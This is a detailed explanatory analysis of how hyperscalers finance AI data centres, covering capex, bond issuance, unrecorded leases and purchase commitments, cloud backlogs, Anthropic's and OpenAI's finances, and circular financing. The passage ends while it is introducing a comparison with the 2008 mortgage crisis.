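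Amazon plans about $220 billion of capex in 2026 and Alphabet $195–205 billion. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts Microsoft's plan at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual accounts do not match the calendar-year totals analysts use for the group. Meta narrowed its range upwards in July, as LionTree (2026) reported, and said it was still investing aggressively to meet demand. In October, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported that Meta's free cash flow had turned negative too.

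Wood projected in May that these companies' capex would rise from 41% of operating cash flow in 2023 to 92% in 2026. That would reduce the amount left after capex from $59 to $8 of every $100 that operations bring in. The remainder also has to cover dividends and takeovers, so a company may want to borrow well before its free cash flow turns negative. Alphabet's capex was 95% of its operating cash flow in the first half of 2026, and after its other spending it had a shortfall of $65.5 billion.

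Individual companies' ratios also vary widely around the 92% average. Alphabet's ratio for the first nine months was 104%, and Amazon's in the third quarter was nearly twice the group projection. A company at 70% can pay for its data centres and dividends, but one at 180% needs new money every quarter.

### More data centres, or dearer ones?

Between July and October, Wood raised his estimate of the four companies' combined capex by $28 billion for 2026, to $723 billion, and by $123 billion for 2027, to $993 billion. His 2026 estimate is fairly close to the companies' own plans, which add up to about $735 billion if Alphabet spends the middle of its range and Meta the top.

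Higher spending does not necessarily mean more computing power. Amazon raised its spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion at the end of July, and Fortune (2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy attributed the increase to higher memory costs. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory to hold a model and the data it is working on, so higher memory prices make almost every AI server more expensive. If Jassy's explanation is right, Amazon would pay 10% more for roughly the capacity it had already planned.

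That $20 billion is about 70% of the $28 billion increase in Wood's estimate for 2026. The actual share may differ, since Wood could already have assumed in July that Amazon would exceed its old plan, but most of the late-summer increase appears to have come from prices. Alphabet said its $15 billion increase, which came before the July note, was mainly due to faster delivery. So about $20 billion of the $35 billion that the two companies added to their plans in July reflected higher memory prices, and most of the rest was for earlier or additional capacity.

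Lenders have reason to care whether higher spending buys more equipment or just covers higher prices. An extra data centre can bring in extra revenue, but a memory chip does no more work when its price rises. If Amazon spends $220 billion on equipment it expected to buy for $200 billion, and cannot charge its customers more, each dollar invested brings in about 9% less revenue. The extra money goes to memory makers, including some whose shares Wood bought in June.

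Amazon can point to unmet demand to defend its spending. Jassy said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and he expected the same problem in 2027. A cloud company with such a shortage may be able to pass some of its higher costs on to customers. In an August note, S&P Global (2026) found that analysts had revised their forecasts in Amazon's favour, apparently because they expected growth and profits at its cloud business to more than offset the near-term burden of the spending.

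The $123 billion increase in the 2027 estimate is harder to divide between price and capacity, because Jassy's explanation covered only 2026. Alphabet alone could account for much of the growth from 2026 to 2027. Gerut reports that its capex is expected to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, though Ashkenazi has put off giving details until the fourth-quarter results.

In May, Wood projected that capex of about $700 billion would take 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, which implies operating cash flow of roughly $760 billion. If that figure covers the same four companies, their operating cash flow would have to grow by about 30% in 2027 to match $993 billion of capex. Alphabet's grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If all four grew at that rate, they would fall about $130 billion short in 2027, before paying dividends or repaying debt.

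## What does the $194 billion count, and what does it leave out?

The $194 billion in Wood's warning covers bonds that hyperscalers sold in all currencies between the start of 2026 and 9 July. Livewire Markets attributes the count to Goldman Sachs and the data company Dealogic. It also reports that hyperscalers' bonds made up a record 9% of US investment-grade supply, a share that had quadrupled since 2022 and more than doubled in the previous twelve months.

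The $194 billion is a gross figure, so it counts new bonds without subtracting old ones that the companies repaid. It also excludes money raised from new shares, rent promised on unfinished data centres and the debts of SPVs. It is the right measure of how much new bond debt investors had to absorb, but it is a poor guide to how much the companies owe or have promised to pay.

### Whose bonds?

Livewire Markets gives no breakdown by company. The group is most likely Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, because Goldman Sachs used those five in a research note reported in *More Big Tech company debt ‘would increase the macro risks’* (Edwards, 2025). Wood's counts are consistent with this. In early July he counted $144 billion for the four companies without Oracle, so Oracle could account for much of the other $50 billion. For 2025, he put the same four companies' bonds at $83 billion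 and, in October, five hyperscalers' bonds at $108 billion, as Long reports. If he counted both in the same way, Oracle sold about $25 billion of bonds in 2025.

The $194 billion is a combined total for four companies, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft sold any of the bonds, though readers of the July headlines could easily have assumed that all four were borrowing heavily in the bond market. When Wood discussed widening spreads in July and again in October, he named Amazon, Alphabet and Meta but not Microsoft. He may have left Microsoft out because it had sold few or no new bonds, but his omission is only weak evidence of that.

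### Were they the largest issuer?

ANI reported that hyperscalers had become the largest issuer in the US investment-grade market, but the 9% share does not establish this. Hyperscalers are several companies that repay their debts separately, not a single issuer. As an industry, banks normally sell far more investment-grade bonds than technology companies do, because they borrow money to lend it out. The claim may hold if it compares hyperscalers with other industries outside finance. Livewire Markets says only that the share was a record.

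The $194 billion and the 9% share of US supply don't seem to cover the same bonds. If $194 billion were 9% of US supply, companies would have sold about $2.2 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the United States in little more than six months, a pace of over $4 trillion a year. But EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, or about 8% of investment-grade issuance worldwide. That implies a world market of about $3.8 trillion, which the US market alone can't exceed. The simplest explanation is that the 9% includes only the hyperscalers' dollar bonds, while the $194 billion also includes their bonds in euros, yen and other currencies.

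Hyperscalers account for a larger share of the growth in corporate bond debt than of new bond sales. Many companies sell new bonds to repay old ones, which doesn't increase the total debt investors hold. Guy LeBas of the wealth manager Janney Capital Management told Edwards in November 2025 that net new issuance in the US corporate bond market was about $600 billion to $800 billion a year. If the hyperscalers repaid little, the $194 billion they borrowed in half a year would equal about a quarter to a third of that annual total. This may explain why bond investors noticed their borrowing even though other borrowers issued more than 90% of new investment-grade bonds.

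### How fast the borrowing grew

Goldman Sachs counted $121 billion of new debt at the five hyperscalers it covered in 2025 up to about 20 November, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Wood's figure for the whole of 2025 is lower, at $108 billion. He counted bonds, while Edwards describes Goldman's figure as debt, so it may include loans. The BIS says only that hyperscalers' gross issuance topped $100 billion that year.

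The $194 billion sold by 9 July was 60% more than Goldman's figure for most of 2025 and 80% more than Wood's for the full year. It was also about seven times what the companies used to borrow in a year.

Several larger totals appeared in the following months, and news reports often quoted one as if it updated another. In July, Axios reported a total from S&P Global and another from Goldman Sachs. Wood updated his own in October. In November, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026) reported the Bank of England's forecast, and *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a count by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

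| Total for 2026 | Who counted | Borrowers | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $194 billion | Goldman Sachs, Dealogic | Hyperscalers, probably five | Bonds in all currencies | To 9 July |
| $302 billion | S&P Global | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Debt and new shares | To 22 July |
| $489 billion | Goldman Sachs | AI-related companies worldwide | Bonds and loans | To July |
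| $229 billion | Wood | Five hyperscalers | Bonds | To his October report |
| Over $305 billion | Bank of England | Six hyperscalers | AI-related bonds | Full-year forecast |
| Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve | All borrowers for advanced computing | Public and some private debt | To October |

S&P's total is $108 billion higher than the $194 billion mainly because it includes share sales. Alphabet raised $49.6 billion by selling shares in the second quarter, which is almost half of the difference. The rest would have to come from other companies' share sales, bonds sold between 9 and 22 July, and differences in method.

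Goldman's $489 billion covers many more borrowers and includes loans as well as bonds. It was already well above the bank's $322 billion estimate for all of 2025. The hyperscalers' $194 billion of bonds equaled about 40% of Goldman's total, so the figure in Wood's July warning left out most of the AI-related borrowing.

Wood's October figure is only $35 billion higher than the one he used in July. Alphabet alone sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, so either the other companies sold very few bonds over the summer or the two counts use different methods.

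The Bank of England's forecast runs to the end of December and includes a sixth company, SpaceX. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the other five as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Estimates differ even for the same companies. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the bonds of the usual five, without SpaceX, at between $228 billion and $296 billion.

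The Fed's $680 billion is the broadest of the six totals, and about five times the $130 billion it counted for all of 2023. The total includes bonds sold to the public and under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade securities not registered for public sale. It excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a borrower sells directly to a limited number of investors. Private credit funds often lend this way, so even this total misses some of the borrowing.

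According to *美联储重磅报告* ("Major report from the Federal Reserve") (樊 [Fan Zhijing], 2026), investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion in debt that the Fed counts. Some of the rest came from weaker borrowers, whose ability to repay depends much more directly on AI. A rise in the Fed's total could therefore come from more borrowing by Amazon or by a company that would struggle if it lost one customer.

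### How 9% and 31% can both be right

The Fed also found that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Goldman's 9% was the hyperscalers' share of all investment-grade bonds, including those sold by banks. The Fed counted more borrowers and measured their debt against a smaller market.

Livewire Markets gives a figure in between, putting AI-related debt of all kinds at 18% of investment-grade supply in the first half of 2026, up from 1% in 2024. Suppose companies sell $1,000 of investment-grade bonds in total, including $90 from hyperscalers and $90 from other AI-related companies. AI's share is then 18%. If banks and other financial companies sell $420 of the total, the same $180 of AI-related bonds is 31% of the $580 that nonfinancial companies sell.

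The real proportions may differ, because the Fed's figure runs to October and its definition of advanced computing may not match Goldman's definition of AI. But the two percentages don't conflict, and the higher one isn't evidence that hyperscalers' share of the market more than tripled after July.

### Leases that have not begun

A company that has leased an unfinished data centre discloses the promised rent in the notes to its accounts, and records a liability only when the landlord makes the building available.

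Suppose a cloud company agrees to lease a building for 15 years and pay $1 billion at the end of each year. The notes show the undiscounted total of $15 billion. On the day the lease begins, the company's accountants calculate what the payments are worth that day. At an interest rate of 5%, the first payment is worth $952 million, because that amount would grow to $1 billion in a year. The last is worth $481 million. Together, the 15 payments are worth about $10.4 billion, which the company records as a liability, along with an asset of the same size for the right to use the building.

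Over the first year, interest adds about $520 million to the liability and the first rent payment reduces it by $1 billion, leaving $9.9 billion. The company's commitment hasn't changed since it signed the contract, but its recorded liability has gone from zero to $10.4 billion and then started to fall. A total of undiscounted lease payments will therefore be higher than the debt that eventually appears on the balance sheet, even if every lease goes ahead.

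The amount recorded also depends on the length of the lease. US data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI equipment typically lasts four to six, so hyperscalers now ask for shorter leases that they can renew. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*, explains that US accounting rules count a renewal only if it is "reasonably certain", which he describes as a probability of more than 70%. If the company in the example signed for five years with two five-year renewal options, and neither renewal was reasonably certain, it would record about $4.3 billion instead of $10.4 billion, even if it expected to stay for all 15 years.

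A five-year lease gives little security to a landlord who is borrowing billions to put up a specialised building, so hyperscalers often add a residual value guarantee. If the company leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount, the company pays the landlord the difference. It has to record this guarantee as a liability only if it is probable that the lease will end without renewal.

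Moody's pointed out that these two rules leave a gap. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company will renew its lease. That is too low for the later rent to count, and the 40% chance that it will leave is too low for the guarantee to count. The company therefore records neither, even though it will almost certainly have to renew or honor its guarantee of the building's value.

### Purchase contracts and other guarantees

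Hyperscalers also sign long contracts for chips, memory, networking gear and electricity. Some are take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't use it all. The buyer generally records no liability for goods that the supplier hasn't delivered. When equipment arrives, the buyer records it as an asset, along with either a liability for the unpaid bill or a reduction in cash.

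A supplier can use a hyperscaler's purchase commitment to raise money long before delivery. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a finding by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that suppliers and data centre developers borrow against the leases, guarantees and purchase commitments of hyperscalers with good credit ratings. The supplier or developer owes the new debt, but lenders make the loans partly because a financially much stronger company has promised to pay.

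According to 樊's account of the Fed report, manufacturers of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, also guarantee the future value of chips that smaller companies put up as security for loans. If the borrower fails and the chips sell for less than the guaranteed value, the manufacturer covers the difference, so it keeps part of the risk that chips it has already sold will lose value.

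### A data centre in Louisiana

Meta's Hyperion project, a data centre campus in Louisiana, combines most of these arrangements. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture to develop the campus with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. The partners expected the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections to cost about $27 billion.

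Meta contributed land and construction work already under way. Blue Owl's funds put in cash, and investors including the bond manager PIMCO lent money by buying debt in a private sale. As a minority owner, Meta keeps the borrowing off its balance sheet, as in the common structure the BIS describes.

Meta agreed to rent the whole campus when it is ready, for an initial four years with options to extend. Four years of rent would not pay off a $27 billion project, which would have left the lenders with a serious risk. So Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation.

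Meta's filings give figures for leases that fit this deal. The leases begin in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion, and the guarantee has a threshold of $28 billion, according to Lichtenberg's February article. Meta judged that a payment under the guarantee was "not probable" and recorded no liability for it.

If Meta keeps renewing, its rent supports the venture's debt, and the guarantee costs Meta nothing. If Meta leaves after the initial term, it would owe nothing under the guarantee as long as the campus is worth at least $28 billion. If the campus is worth $18 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion, assuming the full $28 billion threshold still applies. The most Meta could owe for the initial rent and the guarantee together is $40.3 billion, and only if it left at the first opportunity and the campus had become worthless.

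Meta does not owe the venture's debt, but it has guaranteed much of the value of the property behind that debt. A count of bonds Meta itself sold would leave out all of this borrowing.

### From $662 billion to $4 trillion

Any estimate of such promises depends on which companies and contracts it includes. Between February and November 2026, four widely quoted estimates rose from $662 billion to more than $4 trillion, partly because the companies signed more contracts and partly because each estimate covered more than the last.

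| Estimate | Companies | Latest accounts used | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's: $662 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | End of 2025 | Leases not yet begun |
| Nikkei: $1.65 trillion | The same five | Mostly March 2026 | Leases not yet begun and undelivered equipment |
| Federal Reserve: over $3 trillion | The same five, Nvidia and Broadcom | June 2026 | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees |
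| Bank of England: just over $4 trillion | The same five and SpaceX | Published in November 2026 | Recorded debt, leases, purchase contracts, guarantees and backup facilities |

Moody's uses the narrowest and clearest method. Its analysts went through the five companies' accounts and found $969 billion of undiscounted lease payments, including $662 billion for leases that had not begun. Long reports that Wood compared this with $152 billion at the end of 2023. Alphabet's share rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion in one quarter of 2025, with leases due to start as late as 2031.

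Moody's does not accuse the companies of hiding anything. David Gonzales, one of its analysts, told Lichtenberg that the companies had not avoided a liability "through structuring" but had yet to receive the services that would create one. The agency did say that it might add some of the expected payments to the adjusted debt figure it uses to judge how much the companies can afford.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reached $1.65 trillion by adding long-term contracts for processors and servers that suppliers had yet to deliver. *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026) puts this "hidden debt" at eight times its level four years earlier. Meta had about $420 billion of it and Oracle $273.3 billion. Some of the data are estimates, so the total is approximate. Long dates it to the end of the second quarter, but Nikkei published it on 21 July, before four of the five companies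 had reported that quarter's results. Those four companies' figures must come from March or earlier.

Morgan Stanley's research in August helps explain the jump from Nikkei's total to the Fed's. The bank studied the same seven companies as the Fed and found $1.1 trillion of leases not yet begun, all at the five hyperscalers, and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments. The leases had grown by about two thirds from Moody's figure for the end of 2025. Axios reports that Google's purchase commitments had risen from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion. That is about 40% of the seven companies' purchase commitments on Morgan Stanley's figures. Alphabet's filing gives $811.0 billion for what seems to be a broader set of obligations.

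The Fed divides its own total into more than $1 trillion of leases and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Fed governor Michael Barr called the sum a "potential maximum nominal value". The Fed warns that the commitments are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

The Bank of England's $4 trillion total is higher than the Fed's $3 trillion mainly because it includes debt that hyperscalers have already issued. Adding about $800 billion of recorded debt to the Fed's figure would give $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank's, though the two central banks include different companies. A substantial part of the $4 trillion is on the balance sheet, so it is wrong to call the total off-balance-sheet debt.

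### Why the totals cannot be added

The same lease could appear in all four estimates, so their sum of more than $9 trillion could count it four times. Adding even one of them to a total for bonds can count the same money twice. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a data centre and will repay the loan from the $15 billion of rent a hyperscaler has promised it. Adding the loan to the lease gives $23 billion, although the hyperscaler will pay no more than $15 billion.

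Double counting can also occur within a single estimate. If Microsoft orders $10 billion of servers from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of memory to put in them, the two companies have made $13 billion of commitments for $10 billion of servers. The Fed's estimate includes both companies. Adding purchase commitments to forecasts of future capex would also double count, because much of the equipment that Alphabet has promised to buy will be its capex in later years. These overlaps are hard for outsiders to remove because AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

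The companies receive something for their money, so none of the totals is a forecast of losses. Suppose the cloud company with the 15-year lease stops needing its data centre after five years and finds a tenant to pay half the rent. It has to cover the other $500 million a year for ten years, so it loses $5 billion of the original $15 billion. It would lose more if it found no tenant, and nothing if the tenant paid the full rent. Axios also notes that companies could renegotiate some contracts and that nobody knows exactly when they would pay.

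The totals can also be too low. A company that stays in a data centre for 15 years on a series of five-year leases will pay much more than its first lease commits it to. Even a commitment that doesn't end in a loss can reduce a company's flexibility, which worried Moody's. If AI revenue disappoints, a company can cancel plans for a new data centre fairly cheaply, but it has to keep paying for one it has promised to rent.

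### Two figures for recorded debt

Estimates differ even for debt already on the balance sheet. Barr said in November that the seven companies' recorded debt would pass $800 billion by year-end. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already passed that level by the second quarter. Morgan Stanley's August estimate for the same companies was $770 billion, including leases that had begun, which fits Barr's timing better. Yet Wood cited Nikkei's figure of $1.35 trillion for only five of them.

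Nikkei must have been counting something else, because its figure is much higher even though it covers two fewer companies. Leases don't explain the difference, because Morgan Stanley had already included them. Moody's figures also suggest that Nikkei used a broader measure. Moody's said $662 billion was 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, so that debt was about $586 billion in their latest accounts at the time. The companies borrowed heavily over the next few months, but far less than another $760 billion.

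Nikkei most likely included liabilities that are not borrowing, such as unpaid bills, taxes and money that customers have paid in advance. Alphabet's $29.1 billion of unpaid bills for property and equipment would be an example. Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims* gives Nikkei's figure for Meta's recorded debt as $140 billion, but does not break it down. Translation may also have contributed, since the Japanese word *fusai* can mean debt or liabilities in general.

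In Wood's comparison, the companies' unrecorded promises appear about a fifth larger than their recorded debt. If the $1.35 trillion includes ordinary bills, the promises are more than twice what the companies owe on borrowing and current leases. That ratio is too high as a measure of debt, because it compares undiscounted future payments with already discounted liabilities. In the 15-year example, discounting alone reduced $15 billion to $10.4 billion.

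## Can the customers behind the data centres pay?

The cloud companies' promises to landlords and suppliers look less reckless because customers have promised to pay the cloud companies in turn. The combined backlog (RPO) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle rose from $2.1 trillion at the end of March 2026 to $2.34 trillion at the end of June. That was 186%, or about $1.52 trillion, more than a year earlier, as 龙 reports.

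Wood asked whether the customers would be able to pay. A signed contract shows that a customer wants computing power, but not that it will have the money in 2031. Investors usually find a growing backlog reassuring because a company with signed contracts knows who will use its servers and roughly what they will pay, whereas one that builds without them may end up with empty data centres.

Wood's comparison of these contracts with unsecured loans is loose. A lender hands over the money first, while a cloud company supplies computing power month by month and can stop when the customer stops paying. But the cloud company cannot undo its spending on data centres for that customer, so it loses the missed contract payments, less whatever it saves on running costs and earns from another tenant. Customers have also already paid for some of the backlog. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026), an explainer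 on the news site Second Order, reports that CoreWeave's remaining performance obligations (RPO) of $132.3 billion at the end of September included $10.0 billion of deferred revenue, which is money that a company collects before it delivers the service.

Wood is right that the cloud companies' obligations don't fall when their customers pay them less. If cheaper models undercut the AI developers, the developers may pay less than they promised, but the cloud companies will still owe their own landlords and suppliers, as Global Macro Monitor's *The $2.5 T IOU* (2026) points out.

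### Do two companies owe half of it?

The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic owe about half of the backlog had circulated for months before Wood repeated it in October. In May, Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) repeated a US news site's report that the two developers accounted for more than half of $2 trillion in cloud backlogs, and noted that Reuters could not verify the report. Wood's figure may come from the same count, so it is not necessarily independent confirmation.

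Suppliers' filings often give a large customer's share of revenue but label the customer with a letter instead of a name. According to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), the largest customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter and 33% at its competitor Nebius.

Anthropic's side of the claim became easier to check when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its S-1, the registration statement that a US company files with the SEC before an initial public offering (IPO), it set out the least it must spend with three of the four cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the figures from the amended version of 2 November:

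| Supplier | Minimum spending | Contract period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic's total of $276.2 billion is about 12% of the $2.34 trillion backlog. For the two labs to owe half, or $1.17 trillion, OpenAI would have to owe almost $900 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion. Google is one of several suppliers in that deal, but even if the full amount belonged in its backlog, OpenAI would still have to owe about $745 billion. Wood's figure of half may be correct, but it depends mostly on how much OpenAI owes.

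It could also be too high if it relies on announced deals. Press reports in the spring valued Anthropic's Google contract at $200 billion over five years. The first version of the S-1 gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over just over seven years, though Zinner (2026) cautions in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the two figures may cover different agreements.

Jefferies' technology analysts also estimated that the two labs accounted for about 45% of second-quarter revenue at Google Cloud Platform, 25% at Microsoft's Azure and 6% at Amazon Web Services (AWS). They expected the AWS share to reach 12–18% in the third quarter.

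The Google estimate looks high compared with Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing across all its suppliers in the second quarter. If all of that had gone to Google and made up 45% of the platform's revenue, the platform's total revenue would have been only $12.4 billion. Google Cloud, which also sells office software, took in about $31 billion in the following quarter. The estimate could still be right if OpenAI also buys a lot from Google, or if the analysts counted more than rented computing power.

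### Can the labs walk away?

Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, so it can't leave just because it uses less computing power than it expected. If its spending falls below the minimum in the Google or Amazon contract, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This could matter because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the processors it rents from other companies were arriving late. Across the industry, far less computing power has gone live than customers have bought, according to the newsletter Fintech Brainfood, and a cloud company earns nothing from a data centre that isn't ready.

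Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI are much looser. They could cost it as much as $120.5 billion by 2029, but after early 2027 either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Wood's $2.34 trillion total excludes SpaceXAI, so this exit option doesn't weaken it. In a downturn, however, Anthropic could use the option to stop paying SpaceXAI first and keep more money for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers came to $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of this is in agreements that include termination rights or whose conditions for starting haven't yet been met. That leaves about $680 billion that Anthropic can't easily get out of. OpenAI's cancellation terms are much harder to determine, because its accounts have reached the public through leaks and press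 reports.

Strict terms make the backlog more reliable only while the customer is solvent. A cloud company can sue a bankrupt lab for the unpaid minimum, but it would probably have to wait for payment along with the other creditors.

### Anthropic's money

Wood called both labs unprofitable cash-burners a few weeks before Anthropic published its accounts, but the accounts show that Anthropic generated cash in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that its operations brought in $3.93 billion in that period and its capex was $482 million, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

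Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations. Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, it made an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion.

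The net loss of $23.3 billion says little about Anthropic's ability to pay. Most of it, $21.9 billion, came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments that can turn into Anthropic shares. As the company becomes more valuable, so do those claims on it, and accountants record the increase as an expense. (The same rise in value produced paper gains for the cloud companies that own its shares.)

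Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could draw another $14.8 billion of credit. Its commitments for the next twelve months came to $69.8 billion, and it could have paid these from cash even if revenue had stopped. The base offering in its IPO on 19 November was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for them to sell shares too.

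A missed payment in 2027 therefore seems very unlikely, but the bills grow. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which also has to cover staff pay. Revenue would have to rise by more than half just to match the average commitment. It grew by 47% in the third quarter, so Anthropic could get there within months, though growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before.

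Anthropic's customers are much less firmly committed than Anthropic is. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, customers had contracted to pay Anthropic about $10.8 billion, and its own commitments are now more than eighty times that. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company wrote. A firm contract at Amazon therefore depends indirectly on software firms and banks that can switch to another model next month. Competition is already reducing Anthropic's growth. Discounts and lower prices on new models took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped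 in the third quarter*.

### OpenAI's money

OpenAI fits Wood's description better. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the finance newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, draws on leaked accounts that the *Financial Times* verified. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of almost $21 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. That was more than OpenAI's entire revenue, so it needed investors' money to pay the bill.

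On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, nearly four times its revenue for 2025. Investors were disappointed because a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that investors had raised OpenAI's figure to compare it with that of Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales that cloud partners make on its behalf. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. The newsletter claims only that the falls followed the report, but the obvious reading is that shareholders in these companies now worry about OpenAI's income.

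In early December, Fortune wrote in a headline that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was "reportedly stagnating". Sales may still be rising, because a stagnant growth rate can still be high. But if OpenAI owes the cloud companies $745–900 billion, which is 15 to 18 times its September annualised revenue, it needs years of rapid growth to pay them.

Wood's worry is therefore much better founded for OpenAI than for Anthropic, and OpenAI probably accounts for most of the debt that worries him.

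### Where some of the money comes from

The cloud companies have supplied some of the money that labs such as Anthropic will pay them, an arrangement known as circular financing.

In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and in April Amazon bought about $5 billion. In the same two months Anthropic signed the contracts that now commit it to spend at least $231.3 billion with the two companies. Google and Amazon add these contracts to their backlogs, which helps to justify new data centres that they fund partly with bonds and leases. The developer of a leased data centre can show its bank the cloud company's promise to pay rent. If Anthropic later sells shares at a higher price, it can afford more computing power, and the cycle can repeat.

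A tenant's credit rating can matter more to lenders than the chips securing the loan. *The Price of the Seat*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, compares two loans to CoreWeave secured on the same class of equipment. Moody's rated one A3, well inside investment grade, because it came with a contract from an investment-grade tenant. The other depended on two tenants without investment-grade ratings and was rated below investment grade.

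Suppliers other than the cloud companies also finance their customers. Broadcom leases AI equipment to Anthropic and lends it money for the rent. The loan consists of $42 billion in notes at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, each dollar Anthropic borrows for rent grows to a debt of about $1.54 in five years.

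How worrying this is depends on how much of the money is circular. The $15 billion from Google and Amazon is less than 7% of what Anthropic must spend with them. They have offered up to another $35 billion, but even the full $50 billion would cover only 22%. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, of which Anthropic (2026) attributes $15 billion to earlier promises by hyperscalers. Most of the money for the cloud contracts will have to come from paying customers or outside investors. So Google and Amazon aren't simply funding their own revenue from Anthropic, though investors were paying OpenAI's cloud bill in 2025.

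The further $35 billion would be hardest for Anthropic to get when business is bad and it needs the money most. Google can postpone part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its share $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

According to 樊, the Federal Reserve is concerned that hyperscalers and chip designers own shares in smaller AI companies while also guaranteeing or financing those companies' purchases. In a downturn, they could lose on the shares, the guarantees and the sales together, so their exposure may be much larger than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

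### The comparison with 2008

FT Alphaville quoted the key passage of the blog post behind Wood's property comparison but did not name the post's author. The passage describes data centres built on promises of future purchases as "a credit-like structure tied to tenants whose long-term profitability is uncertain". According to FT Alphaville's summary, the post claims that tenants like OpenAI will keep refinancing their debts without ever repaying them.

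Before 2008, US lenders gave mortgages to many people who could keep up the payments only by refinancing as their houses rose in value. When house prices fell, refinancing stopped, borrowers defaulted, and the banks and insurers that had bought or guaranteed the mortgages needed rescuing.

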